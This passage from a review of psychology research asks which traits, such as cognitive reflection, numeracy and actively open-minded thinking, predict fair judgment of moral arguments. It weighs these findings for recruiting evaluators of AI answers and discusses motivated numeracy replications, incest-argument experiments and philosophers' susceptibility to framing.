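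AOT may do better than cognitive reflection, although the best comparison comes from a ratio-bias task about lottery tickets, which doesn't involve political convictions. *Open-minded and reflective thinking predicts reasoning and meta-reasoning* found that AOT predicted accuracy on this task better and was the only disposition that significantly predicted conflict detection. Conflict detection is sensitivity to a clash between the tempting answer and the correct one, which people may experience only as a slight doubt. Even an able evaluator has no reason to look again if she doesn't notice the clash. However, higher accuracy on conflict problems can come from better logic, less bias, or both. The review by Stanovich and Toplak links AOT to less belief bias, but that evidence concerns testable beliefs. It is largely unknown whether open-minded people also judge the logic of arguments about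 abortion more fairly.

### What validity problems leave out

Validity problems test whether someone can grant a premise she rejects and admit that an unwelcome conclusion follows from it. Judges of ethical reasoning sometimes have to do this. A judge who can't will dismiss valid arguments against her view as confused, when she may only disagree with one premise.

But the instruction to assume that the premises are true excludes much of what a judge of moral reasoning has to do. One of the valid arguments in Gampa and colleagues' first study was that marijuana should be illegal because it is a dangerous drug and all dangerous drugs should be illegal. A participant who rejected it because alcohol is dangerous and legal would lose a point, and if she also supported legalisation, her answer would count as belief bias. Yet an evaluator who raised the same objection would have found the weakest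 part of the argument. Other studies use made-up words, which make such objections impossible because nobody can say whether all mibs are a personal choice. This makes the results easier to interpret but the problems even less like real moral arguments.

Most moral arguments are also not deductive. An AI system that advises a nurse to report a colleague might compare the case with a similar one, predict what will happen if she stays silent, and weigh the harm to patients against her promise of confidentiality. None of these steps makes the conclusion certain, so the argument is deductively invalid even if it is excellent. A perfect score on syllogisms is weak evidence that an evaluator would notice if the comparison were misleading or the system had exaggerated the harm.

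## Experiments on numeracy and politically charged data

Numeracy should help people judge moral arguments that rest on figures. But under the motivated numeracy hypothesis, people use this skill mainly when the figures suit them, so the most numerate people disagree most about political data. If so, an organisation that selected evaluators for numeracy would have an unusually partisan panel.

### The skin-cream and gun-control tables

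The claim comes from an experiment with 1,111 American adults, which Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) report in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. Each participant saw one table of results from an invented study. In one version, the study tested a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

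Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. The correct answer is that users were more likely to get worse, since 74.8% of the 298 users got better, compared with 83.6% of the 128 non-users. Two quicker comparisons wrongly suggest that the cream works. More users got better than got worse (223 against 75), but this leaves out the people who didn't use the cream. More users than non-users got better (223 against 107), but there were more than twice as many users.

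Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the data showed the cream working but the arithmetic stayed the same. The remaining participants saw the numbers presented as results about gun control. The rows showed whether cities had banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. The researchers swapped the headings for half of these participants too, so the right answer was one that liberals would like in one version and conservatives would like in the other.

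The numeracy test had nine problems, including the three from the original CRT, so it partly measured cognitive reflection. The tables were hard, and 59% of all participants got them wrong. On the skin-cream table, numeracy helped a lot and politics made no meaningful difference. Among people in roughly the top tenth on numeracy, 75% got the skin-cream table right, but only 57% got the gun-control table right.

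Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much better people with seven correct answers on the numeracy test did on the gun-control table than people with three. When the right answer suited their politics, the advantage was 21 percentage points for conservative Republicans and 32 for liberal Democrats. When it did not, the advantage was 3 and 11 points, and either figure could be due to chance. People were more accurate when the right answer suited their politics, by 25 points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate. The difference between these gaps is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so numeracy could have widened the gap by as little as 4 points or as much as 36.

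### The identity-protection explanation

Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to identity-protective cognition, the tendency to interpret evidence so that one's beliefs stay in line with one's group. One person's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, so she loses little by being wrong about it, but she may lose a lot, including her friends' trust, if she adopts the other side's view. They argue that reading the evidence selectively is therefore rational for her, although the results can be disastrous for a democracy if everyone does it.

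This could make skilled people more polarized. If the quick comparison in the gun-control table suggests that the ban reduced crime, a liberal likes the answer and stops there, so she gets it wrong whether or not she is numerate. If it suggests that the ban increased crime, she has a reason to look again, but she will find the mistake only if she is numerate. Her skill therefore helps her only when the right answer is the one she wants. Kahan and colleagues also considered whether people simply answered by party without studying the data. If they had, less numerate people would have done as well as more numerate ones whenever the right answer suited them, but they did worse.

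A 2013 experiment by Kahan, described by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) in *Bayesian or biased?*, found something similar without a data table. Participants took the CRT and then rated how valid it was as a test of open-minded and reflective thinking. Kahan told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and told others that climate sceptics do. Participants rated the test as more valid when told that their own side scored higher, and this difference tended to be largest among high scorers. Rating a test's validity is more like judging an argument than reading a table is, so this experiment may be more worrying for using the CRT to choose judges.

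Opinion surveys also seemed to support the claim. Tappin and colleagues cite many in which American partisans with the most education, scientific knowledge or numeracy disagreed most about matters such as climate change, fracking and vaccine safety. But a survey can't show whether these people process evidence with more bias or have just read different things.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers disagree about how often the finding has been replicated. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four successful replications. One, by Kahan and Peters themselves, had 1,596 participants, and another tested 504 Australians using data about climate change. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list the Australian study as the only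 independent success, along with six failures and three mixed results.

Researchers disagree partly because they define "motivated numeracy" differently. Some use it for any tendency to read data in favour of one's own side, and others only for a stronger tendency among numerate people. Connor and colleagues, for example, say that they reproduced the effect even though their numerate participants were no more polarized than the rest. Stagnaro and colleagues class *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, while Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, cite it as confirming that people do better when the right answer suits their politics. Only the stronger tendency among numerate people would be a reason to avoid choosing them as judges.

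Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, mostly British, with either the skin-cream table or a table showing whether a stricter entry policy had increased or reduced radicalization among recent immigrants. Participants' worldviews affected their accuracy on the immigration table in the expected way (p = .03 and .04 on two measures of worldview), but numeracy did not detectably change this effect (p = .72 and .87). This null result is weak evidence. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money, and their calculations imply that they could reliably detect an interaction only if it was about twice as large as the effect of worldview. All participants had also spent ten minutes researching their topic online before seeing the table, which may have changed how they approached it.

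In another experiment, from 2020 and reviewed by Gustafsson and colleagues, 1,202 participants each judged several neutral and political tables whose numbers varied in difficulty. Participants were biased towards their own side even when the numbers were easy, and the more numerate were no more biased than the rest. However, the tables may not have created the situation that identity protection is supposed to explain, because a quick comparison could give the right answer even when the numbers were hard. One hard table had 25 and 7 in its first row and 32 and 18 in its second. The proportions were 78% and 64%, so someone who looked only at the first row and saw that 25 is larger than 7 would get the right answer. In Kahan and colleagues' table, the quick comparisons were always wrong, so a person who disliked the quick answer could benefit from checking it.

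Kahan and Peters have responded that the replications may have failed because of their samples. Many studies use small convenience samples, meaning whoever is easy to recruit, and Kahan and Peters argue that detecting the effect requires a large sample that accurately represents typical Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original experiment, from AmeriSpeak, a panel based on random sampling of the American population, and confirmed with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough.

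Each participant stated a position on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They then took a nine-item numeracy test and read a table about that topic that used the original numbers. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the table right when the answer suited their politics (confidence interval about 5 to 13.5 points). But numeracy helped just as much when the answer did not suit them, with a weight in the analysis of 0.110, compared with 0.111 when it did. The interaction between identity and numeracy was 0.002 (p = .94).

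For gun control, the original topic, the pattern leaned against what Kahan and colleagues would predict. Congenial answers had an advantage of 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, but this interaction was not significant (p = .089). The interaction for taxation leaned in the predicted direction and was not significant either (p = .069). With about 470 people per topic, both could easily be chance.

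This study is the best evidence on whether numeracy increases polarization, because it used the original numbers with a larger sample and more topics. The original estimate was imprecise enough that chance could explain much of it. Americans may also have changed between 2013, when Kahan and colleagues collected their data, and 2022, but the earlier failures make this a less likely explanation.

### Prior beliefs as a rival explanation

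Tappin and colleagues question whether identity explains the original pattern. Swapping the headings of the gun-control table changes both whether the result suits a person's side and whether it fits what she already believes about guns and crime. A liberal may want the ban to work and also have read several reports that such bans work. Anyone who sees a surprising result has a good reason to check the arithmetic, and a numerate person is more likely to find a mistake. Numerate people could therefore be more polarized because they make more use of their prior beliefs, without any wish to protect their identity. In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), the same researchers raise this problem about many experiments.

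One result from the original experiment suggests that prior beliefs mattered. A person with average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to interpret the gun-control table correctly when it showed that the ban had increased crime than when it showed that the ban had decreased it. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected the ban to fail. If both sides shared that expectation, it probably wasn't a way of protecting a partisan identity.

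Stagnaro and colleagues could separate the influence of political identity from that of prior beliefs because they had also measured what participants believed about each policy's effect. When the analysis included both, a match with a person's political identity raised accuracy by 8.1 points, and a match with their prior beliefs raised it by 6.1. Neither effect depended detectably on numeracy (p = .55 and .80). Identity and prior beliefs therefore both seem to influence how people read data, but the study doesn't support the idea that more numerate people rely more on either.

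*Bayesian or biased?* tests the role of cognitive reflection by comparing people's beliefs with what Bayes' rule prescribes. In the first of its two studies, 501 Americans judged how likely it was that each of 16 political statements was true. Half the statements favoured the Democrats and half the Republicans. After each judgment, participants saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew would be correct two thirds of the time. Later they judged all the statements again.

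Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 60% chance that a statement favourable to her party is true, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The signal "true" is twice as likely if the statement is true as if it is false, so it should double her odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The signal "false" should halve her original odds to 0.75 to 1, or 43%. If she is well above 75% after "true", or well above 43% after "false", she has deviated from the benchmark in her party's favour. This method counts a strong prior belief as legitimate and measures only how people respond to new evidence.

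People with higher CRT scores ended up closer to the benchmark, and there was little sign that their deviations from it favoured their own party more than other people's deviations did. This is good evidence that reflective people aren't generally more biased in how they process political information. However, the signal was a single word with a known error rate, so there was almost nothing to interpret. A long moral argument gives a clever reader many more opportunities to find fault, so the result may not apply to such arguments.

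### Congenial answers at every level of skill

People at every level of skill favour answers that suit their views, and more recent studies mostly agree with Stagnaro and colleagues that skilled people are no more biased than others. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024) gave each participant in two UK samples (556 and 1,198 people) two tables about regulations to cut carbon emissions. One table showed that the regulations had worked and the other that they had backfired. Participants rated each table on a scale from 1 (the regulations increase emissions) to 6 (they decrease them). The evidence in the two tables was equally strong, so an unbiased person's ratings should add up to 7. Someone who gives the favourable table a 6 and the unfavourable one a 3 has a total of 9, which is a bias of 2 points towards the regulations.

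Participants' answers leaned slightly towards their own attitudes (correlations of .09 and .11). A score based on two answers is noisy, so the true relationship is probably stronger. The same design gave a correlation of .34 in an earlier study of mask mandates. Numeracy did not clearly change the influence of attitudes in the first sample (p = .07), and the larger second sample showed no sign that it did (p = .91). Need for cognition made no detectable difference in either sample.

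More numerate people did have smaller leans when the researchers ignored direction (correlations of −.12 and −.13). Leans measured this way include mistakes unrelated to opinion, such as giving both tables the same rating. Numeracy thus seems to reduce errors in general without making the remaining errors less partisan.

The evidence on cognitive control is similar. In a preregistered 2025 study, 504 people in the United Kingdom rated news messages. Cognitive reflection probably had only a small relationship with motivated reasoning. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to be associated with less bias than with more. The results for inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response, were inconclusive.

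Highly numerate people lose some of their advantage when the topic is political. Gustafsson and colleagues ran two experiments in the United Kingdom, with 974 and 1,004 people, using the neutral skin-cream table and a political one about whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. In the first experiment, highly numerate people got the neutral table right 88.5% of the time and the political one 68.3%. For people low in numeracy, the figures were 40.8% and 47.0%. The gap shrank from 48 percentage points to 21, and in the second experiment it shrank from 46 to 30. Numerate people were not more biased towards their own side than others, so this isn't motivated numeracy in the strict sense. But an applicant's score on neutral data may overstate her advantage in reading figures about immigration or abortion.

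Gustafsson and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether easier tables would reduce the bias. All participants judged the same table twice, the second time with help. In the first experiment, the help was a written explanation that went through the calculation. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the bias shrank only slightly, perhaps because many people did not read the explanation closely. In the second experiment, the researchers added the percentages to the table, next to the original numbers, and accuracy rose from 51% to 72%.

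The percentages also greatly reduced the bias among people high in right-wing authoritarianism, a measure of conservative and authoritarian attitudes. Before they saw the percentages, 64% were right when the table showed that generous rules had increased support for extremism, but only 31% were right when it showed a decrease. Afterwards, the figures were 64% and 62%. Among people low in authoritarianism, who did better when the table showed a decrease, the gap fell from 19 points to 13.

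These comparisons involve small groups, because the analysis used only people with fairly extreme scores. No control group saw the table twice without help, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Even so, the result suggests that people are less partisan when the right answer is easy to see. An organisation can expect numerate evaluators to judge arguments that rest on figures more accurately, but working out the proportions for them looks like a more promising way to reduce their bias.

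## Experiments with strong and weak moral arguments

Many arguments that a judge of ethical reasoning reads contain no figures to check. Few researchers have given people moral arguments of different strength and tested whether reflection helps them notice the difference. The psychologists Paxton, Ungar and Greene ran the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2012, and a Czech team has since tried twice to repeat it.

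### The story of Julie and Mark

Participants read about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who are travelling in France and decide to have sex once. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. Both enjoy it, and they keep it secret. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues had designed the story to minimize harmful consequences that could justify condemning the pair. It has become a standard example in debates about reason and passion in moral judgment, according to *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, and is known for provoking condemnation that resists argument.

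Each participant then read one of two arguments in the siblings' defence. *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, by Sýkora, Herec and colleagues, reprints both in full. The strong argument is that disgust at incest probably evolved to prevent siblings from having children, because those children were less likely to survive and effective contraception did not exist for most of human history. Julie and Mark used two kinds of contraception, so this reason does not apply to them. Any disgust a reader feels is therefore not enough to justify judging their actions wrong.

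The weak argument is that siblings love each other and making love is the ultimate expression of love, so more sex between siblings would bring more love into the world. Its other claims are that siblings would not be sexually compatible if they were not supposed to have sex, and that those who don't want to should try it at least once.

The 142 participants, from a Harvard study pool, rated the act either immediately or after extra time to think. The strong argument persuaded them more than the weak one did, but only if they had the extra time. This interaction accounted for 4% of the variation that the other factors did not explain. With four groups of equal size, that implies the extra time widened the gap between the effects of the strong and weak arguments by about 0.8 standard deviations, though the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.5).

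Paxton and colleagues assigned the extra time at random, so their main result, if right, shows the effect of giving people time to reflect. It doesn't show that people who score high on cognitive reflection respond better to strong arguments, so it isn't enough to justify choosing reflective people.

### The Czech replications

In the first replication, 347 Czech and Slovak students at Masaryk University in Brno read the same story and arguments in translation. They answered on their phones after lectures, whereas the American participants had used computers. The extra time was two minutes. The table gives the students' average ratings of the act, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

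| | Weak argument | Strong argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra time | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

Neither the argument nor the time made a detectable difference, and the gap was practically the same with and without the two minutes (p = .97 for the interaction). Given the averages and their spread, the time could still have widened the gap, but by at most about 0.4 standard deviations, half the original estimate.

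Sýkora and colleagues think the original result most likely depended on its sample. Their own students found the act much less acceptable than the American participants had, and they suspect that more conservative students hold firmer views about incest. About 65% of the students chose one of the two lowest ratings, so a bad argument could hardly have lowered their ratings, though a good one could have raised them considerably. The researchers also suggest that the original participants may have been more intelligent and so better able to reflect, but this is a guess, because the study reports no measure of intelligence or of any of the four traits.

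Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022) describe this study and a second one, with 717 students, in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*. In the second study, the strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but the effect was very small and did not depend on whether they had time to deliberate. The researchers conclude that time to deliberate either does not change the effect of argument strength or does so only in some samples or settings.

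The first explanation looks more likely. Both replications were preregistered and much larger than the original, and other attempts to make people think longer have done little. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, about 1,500 people judged moral scenarios either under time pressure or after a forced delay. Those with the delay took more than twice as long, but the two groups' judgments differed only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance (p = .09). That experiment involved no arguments, so it tested only whether extra time changes moral judgments. Telling Finnish volunteers to think carefully about fallacies also had no clear benefit.

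### Why arguments on one side are not enough

The label "strong" is open to dispute. Greene has used an evolutionary explanation elsewhere to cast doubt on people's inclination to condemn all incest, and Lott argues in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?* that this attempt fails. The strong argument also concludes only that disgust does not justify condemnation, so a reader could accept every step and still condemn the siblings for another reason, such as the chance that both contraceptives fail. Stanley et al. (2019) found that many people's judgments of taboo acts like this one were sensitive to the likelihood of harm. A careful reader might well rate the argument lower for its claim that there was "no chance" of conceiving a child.

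The weak argument implies that siblings who don't want to have sex with each other should do so. Readers may reject it because they find this repugnant, without noticing any flaw in the reasoning. Participants rated the act rather than the argument, so the results can't show whether they were responding to the flaw or to the repugnance.

For choosing judges, the worst flaw is that both arguments support the same conclusion. Suppose the strong argument moves every reader half a standard deviation further towards acceptance than the weak one does. Among readers who firmly condemn incest, 5% might accept the act after the weak argument and 13% after the strong one. Among more permissive readers, the figures might be 40% and 60%. The gap is 8 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second, even though both groups are equally sensitive to argument quality.

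Reflective people tend to condemn harmless taboo acts less severely, so if researchers added the CRT to this experiment, they could find a larger gap among high scorers even if high scorers were no better at judging arguments. Random assignment does not prevent this, because high and low scorers could still differ in their views about incest.

A signal detection analysis would remove the distortion in this example, because the gap is half a standard deviation in both groups. It would not help if permissive readers welcomed a good argument for their view while opponents dismissed both arguments unread. In the syllogism study by Trippas and colleagues, the more analytic students were better at telling valid from invalid arguments when they disbelieved the conclusion, so a one-sided test could instead overstate the sensitivity of people who reject the conclusion.

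The remedy is to give every participant strong and weak arguments on both sides of each issue, and to ask how good each argument is. Let SF and WF be a person's average ratings of the strong and weak arguments for a proposal, and SA and WA the averages for those against it. Then

sensitivity = [(SF − WF) + (SA − WA)]/2

lean = [(SF + WF) − (SA + WA)]/2

Two invented readers show the difference this makes:

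| | SF | WF | SA | WA | Sensitivity | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| David | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Clara would rank above David on a test with only the arguments in favour, where her gap is 3 and his is 2, but below him on a test with only the arguments against, where her gap is 1 and his is still 2. The full set of arguments shows that they are equally sensitive to quality but that Clara favours one side.

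Such a test needs many arguments. If each rating has a random error of about one point, a sensitivity score based on one strong and one weak argument has a standard error of one point, which would hide most differences between people. With ten of each, the standard error falls to about 0.3. The arguments should also cover several issues, because myside bias may differ between issues.

Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen have written balanced sets of this kind, including one on the death penalty, so the design is feasible. The answer key may be harder to produce, because Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri had trouble finding even short everyday arguments that their experts agreed were good, and moral disputes are unlikely to be easier.

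### The shortage of studies with traits

Few experiments vary the quality of moral arguments and also measure one of the four traits. The Finnish fallacy study comes close, since euthanasia was one of its topics, but it scored only the bad arguments. Much of the other research on reflection and moral judgment gives participants no arguments.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same dilemmas on several occasions, and some changed their verdicts. AOT, need for cognition and CRT scores did not predict who did. People who changed once were more likely than others to change again, whereas the new verdicts should mostly have lasted if people had changed their minds for good reasons. Only a small proportion of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about a dilemma or discussed it with others.

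Much of the change therefore looks like noise. The study can't show who would recognise a weak argument, but it gives no reason to expect people who score high on these traits to give more consistent moral verdicts.

### Philosophers as judges

An organisation could ignore the traits and recruit people with training in philosophy, who evaluate moral arguments for a living. Some philosophers similarly defend their own judgments about hypothetical cases by arguing that, although irrelevant details may shift laypeople's judgments, this does not show that they shift experts' judgments. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, explains this "expertise defense" in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the defence works only if philosophers' moral intuitions are both different from other people's and less influenced by irrelevant factors.

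Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested how the order of familiar cases affects people's moral judgments. In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In the Push case, someone saves the five by pushing a person into the boxcar's path. People are more likely to rate the two acts as equally good or bad if they see Push first, because they then tend to adjust their rating of Switch to match.

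*Instability of philosophers judgments* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) gave early figures from the experiment. The share who rated the two acts as equivalent differed between the two orders by 19 percentage points among philosophers (54% and 73%), 16 among other academics (55% and 71%) and 15 among non-academics (53% and 68%). The final analysis also covered cases about moral luck, such as drunk driving that does or doesn't kill someone, and about the difference between causing harm and allowing it. Order affected all three groups to a similar degree.

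In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers looked for a level of expertise that would protect against the problem. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

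Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch as equivalent when Switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. In a variant where a trapdoor replaces the push, the figures were 46% and 70%. Philosophers showed slightly smaller order effects, but this could be due to chance (p = .08). The share giving equivalent ratings rose from 26% to 56% among professors who specialised in ethics, and from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = .06), so it doesn't show that specialists are more affected by order, but it also provides no evidence that they are less affected.

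Wording mattered even more than order. Participants chose between two responses to a disaster, one with a certain outcome and one that was a gamble. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who already knew about framing effects were no less susceptible.

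The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people spent on the trolley cases but reduced neither the order effects nor the framing effects. This agrees with the Czech finding that extra time has little effect.

Some of these responses might be more reasonable than they look. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the safe option better than the researchers intended. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because people's choices moved closer to an even split after they had seen a similar problem with the opposite wording. If the wording had conveyed different information, it should have influenced choices just as much the second time.

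The order of the cases had a less robust effect on whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. In 2012, 62% endorsed it after one order and 46% after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that order influences philosophers is therefore stronger for judgments about particular cases than for general principles.

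However, all of these experiments measure verdicts. A philosopher whose verdict on the Switch case depends on what she read beforehand may still notice that an argument about the case is circular. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Kuhn's task is closer to an evaluator's job than judging a trolley problem is. They also cite a 2010 study in which philosophers did better on the CRT.

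Neither finding shows that the training produced the skill, because people who are good at arguments may be more likely to study philosophy. This hardly matters for recruitment, as long as philosophers have the skill. But their verdicts on cases seem to need the same precautions as anyone else's, including random ordering and neutral wording.

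## Surveys and dilemma studies of the moral views of high scorers

A test that finds good judges of arguments may also select people with particular moral views. People rate arguments more highly when they agree with the conclusions, so a panel of high scorers could prefer some AI answers partly for their conclusions. If most of the panel held the same views, its members would tend to agree, and their agreement could easily be mistaken for accuracy.

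### Sacrificial dilemmas

Most of the research uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can prevent a larger harm by causing a smaller one, as in the Switch and Push cases. Psychologists call accepting the smaller harm a utilitarian judgment and rejecting it a deontological judgment. The names come from two families of moral theory, though a person can accept one sacrifice without being a utilitarian. Utilitarians hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences for general well-being, while deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even if they have the best consequences.

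Joshua Greene's dual-process model predicts that people with high CRT scores will make more utilitarian judgments. In this model, people have a quick emotional reaction against pushing a man to his death to save five others, and they have to reason about the five lives to overcome it. Overcoming that reaction looks a lot like rejecting the intuitive answer of 10 cents in the CRT's bat-and-ball problem.

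Several studies have found the predicted correlation for the CRT, and others for need for cognition and AOT, but not all studies find it. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, asked 455 Americans how wrong it was to kill some people to save more in three classic dilemmas. Acceptance of the killing correlated at −.02 with the CRT and at .01 with need for cognition. The 95% confidence interval for the CRT correlation ran from −.10 to .07, which makes even a modest positive correlation unlikely. In another sample, 428 Americans judged different dilemmas, and the CRT correlated at .14 with calling the harm appropriate.

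In *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015) doubt that people have to overcome a first reaction to reach a utilitarian judgment. They found that logic and arithmetic problems without a tempting wrong answer could predict utilitarian judgment as well as problems with one. Time spent on the problems also predicted it. Some people may look at all the information from the start, in dilemmas as well as in arithmetic.

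Their explanation is that the CRT is partly a proxy for AOT. People who believe that morality comes from God and that thought cannot help us understand it tend to score low on AOT and to make fewer utilitarian judgments. The CRT overlaps with AOT, so it would correlate with utilitarian judgment too. This may be right for their samples, but it can't explain the .14 in Gouiran and Cova's second sample, where the CRT and AOT were unrelated (−.02).

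### Whether reflection causes utilitarian judgments

Even a reliable correlation across people would not show that reflecting makes anyone more utilitarian. Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested this causal claim in the first experiment of *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, the 2012 paper that also contains the Julie and Mark experiment. They had participants complete the CRT before the moral dilemmas to prompt reflection, and reported that this led to more utilitarian judgments.

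A record of replications of *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* lists two attempts, one from a large project on experimental philosophy and one from a collection of student replications, and both failed. In both of their samples, Gouiran and Cova also gave half the participants the reflection tests first and the other half last, and found that the order had no effect. Three trick questions may not make people more reflective, in which case these experiments never properly tested whether a little reflection makes people more utilitarian. But there is currently little reason to believe that it does.

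A more direct instruction has had a different effect. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes three experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which participants judged 48 dilemmas. The researchers told some participants to think about reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions. The dilemmas varied in whether acting would do more good than harm, and in whether a moral norm forbade the act or called for it. This let the researchers separately estimate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and a general preference for acting or not acting.

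Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms in all three experiments (165, 249 and 503 people), but more sensitive to consequences only in the second. In the third experiment, a group that thought about their intuitions instead did not show the same rise in sensitivity to norms, so the effect seems to come from looking for reasons rather than from thinking for longer. But the researchers did not control which reasons people thought of, and many people may find it easier to put a rule into words than a calculation.

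Asking evaluators to justify their ratings could therefore make their own verdicts lean slightly further towards moral rules, although the experiments did not test ratings of arguments.

### Concern for outcomes and concern about harm

A participant who accepts a sacrifice may care a lot about the people it saves, or may just not mind harming someone. Researchers can't tell which from an ordinary dilemma. In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski proposed separating the two with process dissociation, a method that uses pairs of dilemmas.

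In one pair of dilemmas, a young mother carrying a child falls in front of a car that is going too fast to stop. In the first version, the driver can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. Concern for outcomes favours swerving, but a rule against harming people forbids it, so researchers call this dilemma incongruent. In the second version, swerving would hit a group of schoolchildren instead. Both considerations count against swerving, so the dilemma is congruent.

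The model assumes that a person decides by outcomes in a share U of the dilemmas. In the rest, she rejects the harm at a rate D whatever the outcome, and otherwise accepts it. Let C be the share of congruent dilemmas in which she rejects the harm, and I the share of incongruent ones. Then

C = U + (1 − U)D

I = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and rearranging the second gives D:

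U = C − I

D = I/(1 − U)

Suppose Ella rejects the harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and Felix in only 50%, while both reject it in 40% of incongruent ones. An ordinary study would use only the incongruent dilemmas and score them as equally utilitarian. Under the model, Ella has a U of .50 and a D of .80, while Felix has a U of .10 and a D of .44. Ella cares much more than Felix about both outcomes and harm.

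Gouiran and Cova used ten such pairs in their second sample. The table compares the correlations for direct answers with those for U and D. The last two columns exclude people who accepted the harm in more than three congruent dilemmas, a pattern that suggests confusion, carelessness or unusual indifference.

| Measure | Calls the harm appropriate | U, everyone | D, everyone | U, some excluded | D, some excluded |
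|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | .14 | .00 | −.12 | .12 (not significant) | −.04 (not significant) |
| Belief-bias syllogisms | −.05 (not significant) | .35 | .25 | .24 | .01 (not significant) |
| AOT | −.11 | .30 | .26 | .17 | −.07 (not significant) |

People high in AOT looked slightly less utilitarian than others in their direct answers. Process dissociation showed that they were more concerned about both outcomes and harm, and that these two differences largely cancelled out in the direct answers. With the odd responders excluded, only the greater concern about outcomes remained. The small correlation between CRT scores and direct answers apparently came from less concern about harm, and it is unclear how much of that was due to careless answering.

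Two other papers used the same kind of method. *Reasoning supports utilitarian resolutions to moral dilemmas across diverse measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2021) reports eight studies in which reasoning ability and a reflective style correlated with a preference for utilitarian solutions but not with concern about harm. *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs* (Byrd and Conway, 2019) reports this pattern only for arithmetic tests such as the CRT. People who did well on logical problems scored higher on both utilitarian and deontological tendencies.

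All three studies indicate that people who reason well are not generally less troubled by harm, but the results differ on whether such people are more troubled by it than others. In Gouiran and Cova's data, the correlation between logic and D disappeared after the exclusions, so poor attention among low scorers may explain Byrd and Conway's result. Another possible explanation is that people have good reasons for refusing to cause harm. Conway suggests in Medical Xpress' *Researchers advance the study of ethical decision-making* (2019) that deontologists may think letting people break moral rules would undermine society.

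Byrd offers a simpler account of the arithmetic tests in *Upon Reflection, Ep. 2*. Utilitarian answers may depend more on mathematical information than on reflection, and someone who is comfortable with numbers may give more weight to "five" and "one". Spears (2021) provides some support for this, reporting that scores on both a numeracy test and the CRT predicted utilitarian answers when participants got no feedback. If Byrd is right, using number problems to choose judges would favour people who find numbers persuasive in ethics, whether or not they reflect more.

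### Tolerance of other people's conduct

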